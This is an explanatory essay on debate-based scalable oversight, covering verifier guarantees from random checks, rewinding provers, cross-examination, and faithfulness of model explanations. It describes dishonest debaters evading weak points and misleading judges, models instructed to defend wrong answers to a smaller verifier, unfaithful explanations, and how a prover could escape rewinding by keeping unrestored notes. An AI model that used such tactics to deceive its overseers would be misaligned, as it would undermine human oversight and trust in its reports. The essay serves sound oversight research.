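# Interpretability and debate-based oversight: when a judge can trust an argument it cannot fully check

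## Debate, its judge and what interpretability can mean

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human overseers. Two AI systems argue against each other over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which one has won. Developers would use the verdicts mainly to train the model to produce winning arguments. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the method before any language model could hold such a debate.

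Debate is needed because the usual way of training models on human opinion has a weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This assumes that people can recognize a good answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot tell true from false, the same procedure trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Collecting more ratings does not fix this, because every rater who believes a falsehood will still score it highly.

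How well a person can judge an AI's work directly depends on the task. A person can show a robot how to grip a cup, and can recognise a successful backflip without being able to demonstrate one with the robot's unfamiliar body. Long legal contracts are difficult even to evaluate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and that paying experts to read a whole contract for one training label is far too expensive. The problem is worse for autonomous AI agents, whose full output even an expert would find very hard to judge directly, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

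A second AI system can be used to point out flaws in the first one's answer, but its objections may be wrong, and the human may be no better at judging them than at judging the answer. Someone then has to find the flaws in the objections, and so on. Irving and his co-authors turned this regress into a game.

### The debate game

Both debaters see the question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, then names a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The same model can play both sides, which keeps them equally skilled. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

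This reward does not refer to truth, since no one in the debate can measure it. Debate relies instead on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be settled case by case. If the hypothesis holds, a debater who opens with a falsehood will lose to a competent opponent, so training will reward honesty.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange should end when the side due to speak no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal for stopping, because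 the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

The debaters leave out most of what is relevant to the choice, including the beaches, the Alaskan summer and the case for Hawaii. All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form a tree far too large for anyone to read, and the right answer depends on the whole tree. The judge sees only one path from the root to a leaf, so we need a reason to think that path is enough.

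In the shortest debate, Alice makes one statement x about a question q and Bob makes one reply y. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge would then side with Alice. Alice deserves to win if there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y. The judge cannot check every y, but Bob wants to win, and if he plays well he will pick the reply that hurts Alice most. If that reply fails, the others would have failed too, so the judge only needs to consider that one. The same reasoning applies at each further turn. It also explains why a debater who changes course should lose. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she has admitted that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Similarly, the best first move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and a novice can count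 the final score.

The judge can reliably infer something about the tree from a single path only if the debaters play well. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, Alice's objection stands, and the judge draws a false conclusion about the tree. With perfect play and an idealised judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger than what such a judge could check alone. But no practical system plays perfectly, and a long argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

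### The pixel experiment of 2018

The one experiment in *AI safety via debate* (2018) is still the simplest case of debaters exposing evidence that a judge can check, though it is now of historical interest because it involved no language and no human judge. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The experimenters first trained a small neural network to act as the judge by naming a digit from six nonzero pixels picked at random, or from four in a second version. Two players then saw the whole image, but the judge did not. One player had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge had six (or four).

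A search program, rather than a trained model, played both debaters. It had full access to the judge network and chose each pixel after 10,000 trial continuations. In the main version, both players named their digit before the first pixel, and the player whose digit then got the higher score from the judge won. The program tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won the image if any of them succeeded. In a version that was harder for the honest player, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

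| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, lie left open | Honest player wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

So six pixels, half of them chosen by a player trying to deceive the judge, helped the judge much more than six random ones. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, offers the intuition that an image probably holds more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to a digit in advance. An honest player who knows that the opponent is claiming a 6 can look for pixels that a 6 would not have, whereas a liar who has not committed can adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed.

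The liar won mostly on a few digits, where it could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because players could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player was not allowed to show one.

It is unclear how far this carries over to debate in words. The experiment assigned one player to be honest, so it tested whether honesty wins, but not whether players would learn honesty through training. Players could also choose misleading pixels but could not forge them, which gave the judge a guarantee that ordinary conversation lacks. Irving and colleagues accept that debate needs evidence of this sort, since two people cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it. Michael and colleagues provided similar evidence for text. Their debaters argued about a short story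 that the judge had not read, and the software highlighted verbatim quotations, so the judge could rely on those words even while distrusting the rest of what the debaters said.

### Provers, verifiers and the lone consultant

Debate takes its vocabulary from computer scientists, who had studied the same division of labour for decades before anyone applied it to language models. A strong party, the prover, makes a claim and supplies evidence for it. A weak party, the verifier, checks the evidence and decides whether to accept the claim. A procedure is complete if the verifier will, with high probability, accept a true claim that the prover argues honestly. It is sound if the verifier has only a small probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does. Neither property is useful alone, because a verifier can achieve completeness by accepting every claim or soundness by rejecting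 every claim.

A debate has two provers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt the definitions. They fix two numbers, c above one half and s below it. If the claim is true, an honest debater defending it must convince the verifier with probability at least c against every possible opponent. If the claim is false, an honest debater attacking it must keep the probability that the verifier accepts it at or below s, again against every possible opponent. The dishonest side may use unlimited computation and the honest side may not, which formalizes the requirement that telling the truth be easier than lying. A verifier facing a single prover must catch a lie unaided, whereas the guarantee in a debate also depends on the honest opponent and fails if that opponent is not capable enough.

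These definitions describe verifiers that never make mistakes, but real ones do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses language models in both roles, describes how a verifier near the limit of its competence in a subject may reject good arguments for no good reason (a failure of completeness) or miss the flaw in a bad one (a failure of soundness). On a very hard set of questions, the verifier's verdicts fell to nearly chance level.

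Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a condition without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to a debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half of the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They also double the consultant's length limits so that the judge gets as much argument per round as in a debate. They describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF because in both a non-expert faces one unreliable expert, but a consultant with the wrong answer deceives on purpose, whereas a model trained by RLHF might only drift into deception.

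Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges with no expertise in them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a reliable change. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

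### Three things called interpretability

A judge deciding whether to trust an argument may ask for it to be interpretable, which can mean at least three different things.

In one sense, an argument is interpretable if the judge can follow it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use the word legibility for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Legibility depends on the reader, since a proof that a mathematician can follow may make no sense to other people.

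Another request is for faithfulness, meaning that the reasons a model states match what produced its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates this from plausibility, since an explanation may be fluent and persuasive and still leave out the computations that mattered. Faithfulness is a claim about causes, so it needs a causal test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a simple one for the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The test replaces a step with its logical negation and lets the model continue. If the answer stays the same, that step did not affect it.

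Reading a model's reasoning is a weak substitute for such tests. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at successive steps, had the model finish it many times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the reasoning included two similar remarks about a possible mistake. One did not change the chance of reaching the original answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, asked to use the text to identify the steps that mattered, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed.

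The remaining request is for white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. Such access is a kind of evidence, whereas legibility and faithfulness are properties of a text. It has also given researchers a clear example of an explanation that was legible and correct but unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents the example for general readers, drawing on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method that children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and the total is 95. Every step is right and anyone can check it. Inside the model, however, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out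 its last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

Suppose instead that a model works through a tax question entirely in Finnish, that each written step really does lead to the next, and that nothing which affected the answer is missing. This record is faithful but useless to a judge who reads only English. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed), so reasoning in a language other than the user's can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. A translator would solve the Finnish problem, but would not help if the reasoning relied on mathematics that the judge had never learned.

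What white-box access reveals can also be hard to read. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The debaters could do this work instead of the judge. *AI safety via debate* proposes giving each debater the other's activations from earlier turns, and predicts that this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bob might then know for certain that Alice is lying and still have to persuade a judge who cannot read her activations.

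Whether a model's explanation needs to match how it reached its answer depends on what the judge is trying to find out. Someone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59 can accept 95 because the schoolbook method confirms it, even if the model used another method. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) defends this view in general and calls it verifiability without transparency. It argues that a user can accept a claim because it has passed suitable checks, without access to the model's internal state or an account of how the answer arose. But someone who wants to predict where the model will go wrong on other sums learns little from an explanation about carrying the 1 if the model didn't add that way. Similarly, if a model reaches a decision through bias and then gives sound legal grounds for it, the argument is good but hides what an auditor most needs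 to know. Before accepting a conclusion, does a judge need an argument the judge can check, a true account of how the model reached the conclusion, or a view of the model's internal states?

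## How checking part of an argument can justify accepting it

For some conclusions, a judge who checks enough randomly chosen parts of an argument can keep the chance of accepting a false conclusion below a fixed limit, even with most of the argument unread. The judge doesn't need to see the model's internal states or have a true account of how it found its answer, and the limit holds even if the model is far cleverer than the judge and is trying to deceive. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. Their proof is probably the strongest case for trusting a model without looking inside it, but it depends on conditions that many arguments do not meet.

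### Random checks on a conference schedule

Suppose a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. For the claim to be true, each session must take place when its speakers and room are available, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, comparing those two entries is enough to reject the schedule. Accepting the schedule is harder, because a check that finds no conflict is only weak evidence about the parts that nobody has checked.

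The organizer lists all the requirements before talking to the model. In each round she draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule violates at least one, each draw finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, so a false claim passes a single check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. The model cannot improve these odds by arguing well, because it controls neither the draw nor the records. For example, if the organizer draws the requirement about Lee's two sessions, the check fails whatever the model writes.

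She combines the results in a running number called the evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. She accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. With a limit of 5%, the threshold is 20. If she runs out of time before reaching it, she rejects the claim by default, even though she has found nothing wrong with it.

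The guarantee covers every possible prover because the evidence value does not grow on average when the claim is false. If the value is M, the next check passes with probability at most q and raises it to M/q. Otherwise, the value falls to zero. The average after the check is therefore at most q × M/q = M. Similarly, a gambler who enters a fair casino with 1 euro and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 euros, since a better chance would push the gambler's average holdings above 1 euro. A false schedule likewise has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching an evidence value of 20.

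This argument does not depend on what the model knows, what it is trying to achieve or how it produces its replies. The bound q only has to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and a fresh random draw ensures that. The organizer can also look at the running value after every check and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold, whereas stopping early in this way would invalidate an ordinary statistical test with a fixed sample size.

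To know how far to trust a schedule that has passed the review, the organizer needs some idea of how often the model gets schedules right, as well as the evidence value. Suppose that nine in ten of the model's schedules contain a conflict, and that the review accepts 5% of those along with all of the good ones. About 31% of the accepted schedules would then contain a conflict, so an evidence value of 20 does not mean that a schedule is 95% likely to be free of conflicts.

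A person checking a claim can also make mistakes, such as misreading a timetable. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues let c be a lower bound on the probability that the human carries out a check correctly. They assume the worst case, in which a botched check always passes a false claim. The chance of a false claim passing then rises from q to 1 − c(1 − q), so each pass provides slightly less evidence.

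I would be wrong to treat c as a fact about the person alone.

The model cannot influence the draw, but it can still influence the organizer, for instance by supplying accurate records in a form that is easy to misread. The bound must hold even when the model does this, so an average success rate among test subjects would not establish it. The organizer still needs answers she can understand, but only to the small question she asks in each round.

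### How many checks are enough

Suppose the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, and the organizer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. Each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so she needs 59 passes in a row. Going down the list would settle the matter in 20 checks. Random draws take longer partly because they can repeat a requirement, but even without repeats she would need to check 19 of the 20. That leaves a 1 in 20 chance, equal to her 5% limit, that the violated requirement is the one she left out.

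If the schedule violates five of the 20 requirements, each pass multiplies the value by 1/0.75, and 11 passes are enough. When the organizer checks correctly only 90% of the time, the two required numbers of passes become 66 and 12. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' formulas to these cases and two others. Its last column gives the guaranteed minimum chance that a schedule with no conflicts survives the review, assuming the model always supplies the right records.

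| Requirements violated, out of 20 | Passes needed, perfect checking | Passes needed, 90% reliable checking | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim, 90% reliable checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 66 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29 | 32 | 3% |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | 28% |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 53% |

Sampling saves work only when a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks. The length of the list matters much less. If a quarter of 1,000 requirements are violated, 11 passed checks still suffice, but if only one is violated, the organizer needs 2,995.

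She also has to choose her row of the table before she starts checking. One double booking makes the schedule invalid, so unless she has reason to think that conflicts come in groups, she has to plan for only one. If she stops after 11 passes and the schedule has one conflict, she will miss it about 57% of the time.

The values in the last column are low because every extra check gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. The guarantee multiplies the probabilities that the model answers adequately and the human checks correctly in each round, and at 0.9 per round, the product over 12 rounds is only 0.28. The actual rate may be higher, since not every error would lead to a rejection. If reliability rises to 99%, the case with five violations needs 11 passes, and a true claim survives with probability of at least about 90%.

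An organizer who notices a suspicious entry would normally check it rather than draw another at random. Zhang and colleagues let her do this in some rounds, provided that she fixes the probability of a random draw in advance. Only the random draws contribute to the guarantee. With 100 requirements and 90% reliable checking, she needs 332 passes if every round is a random draw, and 1,663 if she draws at random only a fifth of the time. An opponent who had read the whole schedule might send her straight to Lee's two sessions, but such advice does not reduce the number of passes this bound requires.

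### Making one error show up in many checks

A judge can sometimes choose checks so that a single error affects many of them. Zhang and colleagues use a classic example, Freivalds' check for matrix multiplication. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B, gives a third matrix, C. Checking random entries of C would be a poor test, since as few as one of its 400 entries might be wrong. Instead, the judge picks a random list t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by t.

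If C is wrong anywhere, the comparison fails for at least half of all possible lists. When an entry in column k of C is wrong and the other elements of t are held fixed, switching the kth element between 0 and 1 changes the discrepancy in that entry's row, so the row can match for at most one of the two settings. Each check therefore catches a false claim with probability at least one half, and five checks reduce the chance of accepting one to at most about 3%.

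Small checks like these can also suit a fallible person better than one complete check. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets it right 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. Five random checks with the same total effort lower that bound to 3.3%, while still accepting a true claim at least 91.1% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assumed these reliabilities rather than measuring them, and direct multiplication also meets both of their targets when they halve its assumed mental load.

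Few arguments in ordinary language have a structure that spreads errors this way. A long argument with one flawed step is more like the schedule with one conflict. Formal proof checkers avoid the problem, but only for claims that someone can state in a formal language.

### Returning the prover to a saved state

Checking a few samples may also expose a false result when a computation depends on many separate judgments. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) study computations that repeatedly consult an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the verifier cannot see, such as human judgment or a large database. One of their motivating examples is a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken.

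The method assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers would not change the output. Suppose a computation makes a million oracle queries and is robust to errors in 10% of the answers. A prover who claims a false output must then have more than 100,000 wrong answers in its record. Choosing 29 answers at random and comparing them with the oracle's would miss every wrong answer less than 5% of the time.

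The verifier also has to check that the claimed answers lead to the claimed output. So the prover encodes a record of the computation with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The verifier can then test the record by reading a small part of the encoding, with some further help from the prover.

Sampling works only if the prover settles its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will inspect. The conference schedule was already on paper, so its entries were fixed, but the record of a huge computation may be too long to send. If the verifier instead asked for entries one at a time, a dishonest prover could adjust each reply to fit the questions it had already received.

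Guan and colleagues prevent this by relying on the developer's control over the machine that runs the model. The developer saves the model's state just after it has computed the record, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the other questions, so the saved state determines in advance how it would answer each possible question. This method fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the developer does not restore, which is a serious limitation for an AI agent with access to files or the internet.

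Unlike debate, this method does not require any of the AI systems to be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi had already removed that assumption for robust computations, but the verifier had to do much more work in their protocols. With rewinding, the verifier's work after a one-time preparation depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is. The proof covers dishonest provers with unlimited computing power, if the developer can restore their state.

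The experiment reused the judge from the 2018 pixel debates, a network that predicts a digit from six pixels of an image. Each computation ran this network on many random six-pixel views of one image and tested whether most of its predictions matched a candidate digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. The theoretical chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

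This shows that the protocol runs and that the number of queries depends on robustness rather than size. So few queries were enough because about 30% of the answers would have had to change to reverse the typical result. But Guan and colleagues selected 50 images whose smallest computations met a minimum level of robustness, so the experiment cannot show how common robustness is. They drew the views at random, whereas players in the 2018 experiment chose pixels to mislead the judge. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without any prover by sampling about as many views. They report runs only with honest provers, so only the proof supports the claim that the protocol protects against cheating.

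The savings in time were smaller than the savings in queries. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million views, and the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the largest computations. The comparison favored direct evaluation, which only had to look up stored answers. Saving queries would matter far more if each answer required a human judgment.

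It is less clear how many important questions are robust. A question decided by a majority vote over thousands of similar judgments often is. But whether a company broke the law may depend on one email, and a prover could then secure a false verdict by lying about that email alone.

### Verifiers that choose their own questions

Most conversations with a language model have no complete list of requirements and no known chance of catching an error. Zhang and colleagues also simulated conversations like these. One language model gave an answer with supporting claims, and a second model, the verifier, challenged whatever looked weakest before accepting or rejecting the answer. The researchers compared the answers the verifier accepted without revision with all the others.

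On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the verifier's acceptance was often a sign that an answer was correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 93.5% of the answers accepted without revision were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. The results were similar for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, at 97.6% and 62.8%. For a pair of Gemini models, the figures were 97.3% and 90.7%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The Gemini prover began with only eight wrong answers, so its verifier had few errors to catch.

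The Claude pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection. Haiku accepted 32.1% of the answers that were wrong from the start and only 25.0% of those that were right. It may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier did better, accepting 73.5% of the right answers, but also accepted 36.9% of the wrong ones.

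Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of these runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked it to be convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 9.1% of runs. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results do not test the mathematical guarantee, because the verifiers made no prescribed random checks and used no evidence threshold. The simulations also covered only two styles of deception, while the guarantee must hold for every possible prover. No humans took part, so the simulations do not estimate how reliably people would carry out such checks. They do suggest that holding up in conversation is much weaker evidence for an argument than passing a check with a known chance of exposing an error.

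### A novice and two experts

Sometimes a judge cannot check any of the premises that matter. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what a novice can reasonably conclude when two experts disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. In the holiday debate, the judge could ask the passport office whether an expedited service exists, but in a dispute between two specialists most of the important premises will be esoteric.

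A novice can be directly justified in accepting an argument's conclusion by having good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support it. Goldman argues that a novice can also be justified indirectly. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never offers one in return. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more about the subject and is therefore more likely to be right. If so, the novice has a reason to think that this expert has good reasons for their view.

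Goldman treats this as an indicator, not proof. He gives even less weight to the speed and smoothness of the replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A novice can also look at the experts' track records, credentials and interests, and at whether other experts agree. But agreement adds little if the others simply repeat a leader's view. A judge should be similarly cautious when several copies of one language model agree.

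Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices cannot use the indirect route where they most need it. Winning the exchange may distinguish a prepared speaker from an unprepared one, but in a public dispute like the one over climate change, both sides will have prepared. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and can gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks the criteria only let them extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will apply the same criteria and go wrong.

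Levy's objection is strong against Goldman's inference from performance to expertise, but AI debate can rely on a different inference. When the same model argues both sides, neither debater knows more than the other, so superior knowledge cannot explain why one wins. If one side wins clearly, a better explanation may be that it had the easier case to defend. This supports the winner's answer only if true answers are generally easier to defend before that judge, a hypothesis that debate already depends on. Levy's worry remains even when the debaters are equally skilled, because polished presentation may help a false answer more than a true one.

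Goldman's advice to consider the experts' interests is also less useful here. Alexander Guerrero asks what a novice should do when all the available experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the novice's own. Debate puts the judge in that position by design, since both debaters argue to win.

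## How decomposition and cross-examination make debaters show their reasoning

An opponent can look for the weak step in a long argument and point the judge to it, so the judge does not have to find it by chance. If an opponent points out that two of Lee's sessions in the conference schedule overlap, the organizer can reject the schedule after checking only those two sessions.

If the opponent can only name two sessions that don't overlap, she may also accept the schedule after one check. But her 5% limit came from the random draw and no longer applies, so her confidence depends on the opponent's skill at finding overlaps.

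### Following one claim down to a leaf

Most claims do not come with a list of requirements, so the debaters have to break them into parts themselves. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, illustrates this with prime numbers. Alice claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. Bob objects, so she has to say where they are, and she answers that 5 are up to 10 and 4 are above 10. These add up to 9, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the parts must be wrong. Bob knows that there are only 4 primes up to 10 and challenges that part. Alice divides it again, into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10, and Bob challenges the 2. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and decides the whole debate against Alice without counting the primes up to 20.

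Each round halves the range, so narrowing a billion numbers to one takes only about 30 rounds. *AI safety via debate* uses this method to show how a judge can settle a count that would take far too long to check directly. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number. If Alice's total is right, she can give correct counts all the way down, and Bob has no winning challenge. If it is wrong, every division leaves at least one wrong part for Bob to follow. A long simulation works similarly, provided it has no randomness. Alice states the result halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

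This procedure works only if the sub-claims together support the conclusion and the opponent knows which sub-claim is wrong. Addition guarantees the first condition in the prime debate, but in an ordinary argument the debaters may disagree about whether the sub-claims support the conclusion.

### Rules against evasion

Barnes and her colleagues tried debate with people as debaters and judges, using short but confusing physics problems. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. But when the debaters could write whatever they liked, debate did not work reliably, even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on it.

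The dishonest debaters often won by avoiding the weak parts of their arguments. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a new question to regain control of the conversation. The judge had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had answered.

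The researchers gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and may object to each other's claims. A debater can concede or contest an objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater who avoids the point loses on it. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection to pursue.

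This structure did not stop debaters from misleading the judge with true claims. If every claim is true but together they suggest something false, the honest debater has no false claim to attack. In *Debate update*, which covers work up to December 2020, Barnes and Christiano solve this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said. The honest debater can then debate that question and explain why the true claims do not support the conclusion. They also ask judges to compare answers instead of deciding whether a claim is true, because a sentence such as "The King of France is bald" has no obvious truth value when France has no king.

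Another problem arose when a random draw decided which debater would choose the next branch. The dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever they won the draw, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. Under the new rule, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose a branch. If neither wants to do this, the debate ends, and if both do, a random draw decides who chooses.

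Claims about probabilities need a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training would reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule based on how strongly the outcome favors one debater's probabilities over the other's. With scores measured in bits, the overconfident debater gains about 0.03 when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the overconfident debater can expect to gain about 3 bits and lose about 15, so a debater trained to maximize its expected score does better by giving the honest figure.

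Sometimes an honest debater knows that two claims cannot both be true but doesn't know which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance would hide the conflict between them. The rules let the debater say that claim A has a 50% chance of being true and that claim B has no chance if A is true.

The judge is also told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can treat it as true, and if the judge catches one of them lying, that debater should lose. This is much easier than weighing two long arguments against each other. But early in training, both debaters may be somewhat dishonest. The researchers worry that a judge who recognizes only perfect honesty would not reliably reward the less dishonest debater, so the model might never learn to debate honestly.

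### Exposing an ambiguous word

Breaking an argument into short claims makes ambiguity easier to exploit, because each claim loses some of its context. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water a floating object pushes aside) increases, so water spills over.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But the pocket of air had also been pushing water aside, so the total displacement has not changed and nothing spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill over, but it doesn't increase, because the object weighs almost the same as before. The argument fails on both readings, but the debater can hide this by meaning the ice alone when the opponent attacks the premise,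 and the ice with its air when the opponent attacks the inference.

Asking the debater what they meant may not help, since they can see which part is under attack and choose the more convenient meaning. In cross-examination, the opponent instead questions a copy of the debater saved just after the original statement, so it has not seen the rest of the debate. The opponent asks whether the displacement includes the air. The opponent then attacks the inference if the copy says it means only the ice, or the premise if it includes the air. The opponent can ask the same question several times and show the judge any contradiction. If the copy refuses to answer, the opponent can rephrase the question and then quote the evasive replies.

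Alice's claim about the primes between 5 and 10 contains the same trick. If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7. But she has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5, so her two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. Once Bob learns from a saved copy whether the range includes 5, he knows whether to challenge the count or the addition.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the developer of a language model can get such a copy by running the same model without the later messages. The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues relies on the same idea. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the physics debates could only approximate the rule. One option was to go back to the original statement whenever an answer surprised the opponent, and replay the debate from there. This depended on good faith from both sides. Barnes and colleagues had the impression from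 their own debates that cross-examination helped, but they did not measure its effect.

They also suspected that the game might have no stable solution. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, but its copies have to agree with one another, and the opponent is the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move or lose, but have no secret way to agree on one. Without a stable solution, training might produce strange behavior instead of settling on honest answers.

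A debater who gets through cross-examination has committed to one consistent argument, but may not have used that argument to reach its answer. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have used intuition or shortcuts, and then has to justify these to the judge or build a longer argument without them. These rules can help a judge decide whether a conclusion is true, but they don't test whether the argument is faithful to the debater's actual reasoning.

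### What a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory offers a way to compare these methods. It groups problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. In these results, the judge works in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

| Help available to the judge | Problems the judge can settle | Example |
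|---|---|---|
| None | P | Testing whether a given number is prime |
| One proposed answer to check | NP | Confirming that a proposed schedule has no conflicts |
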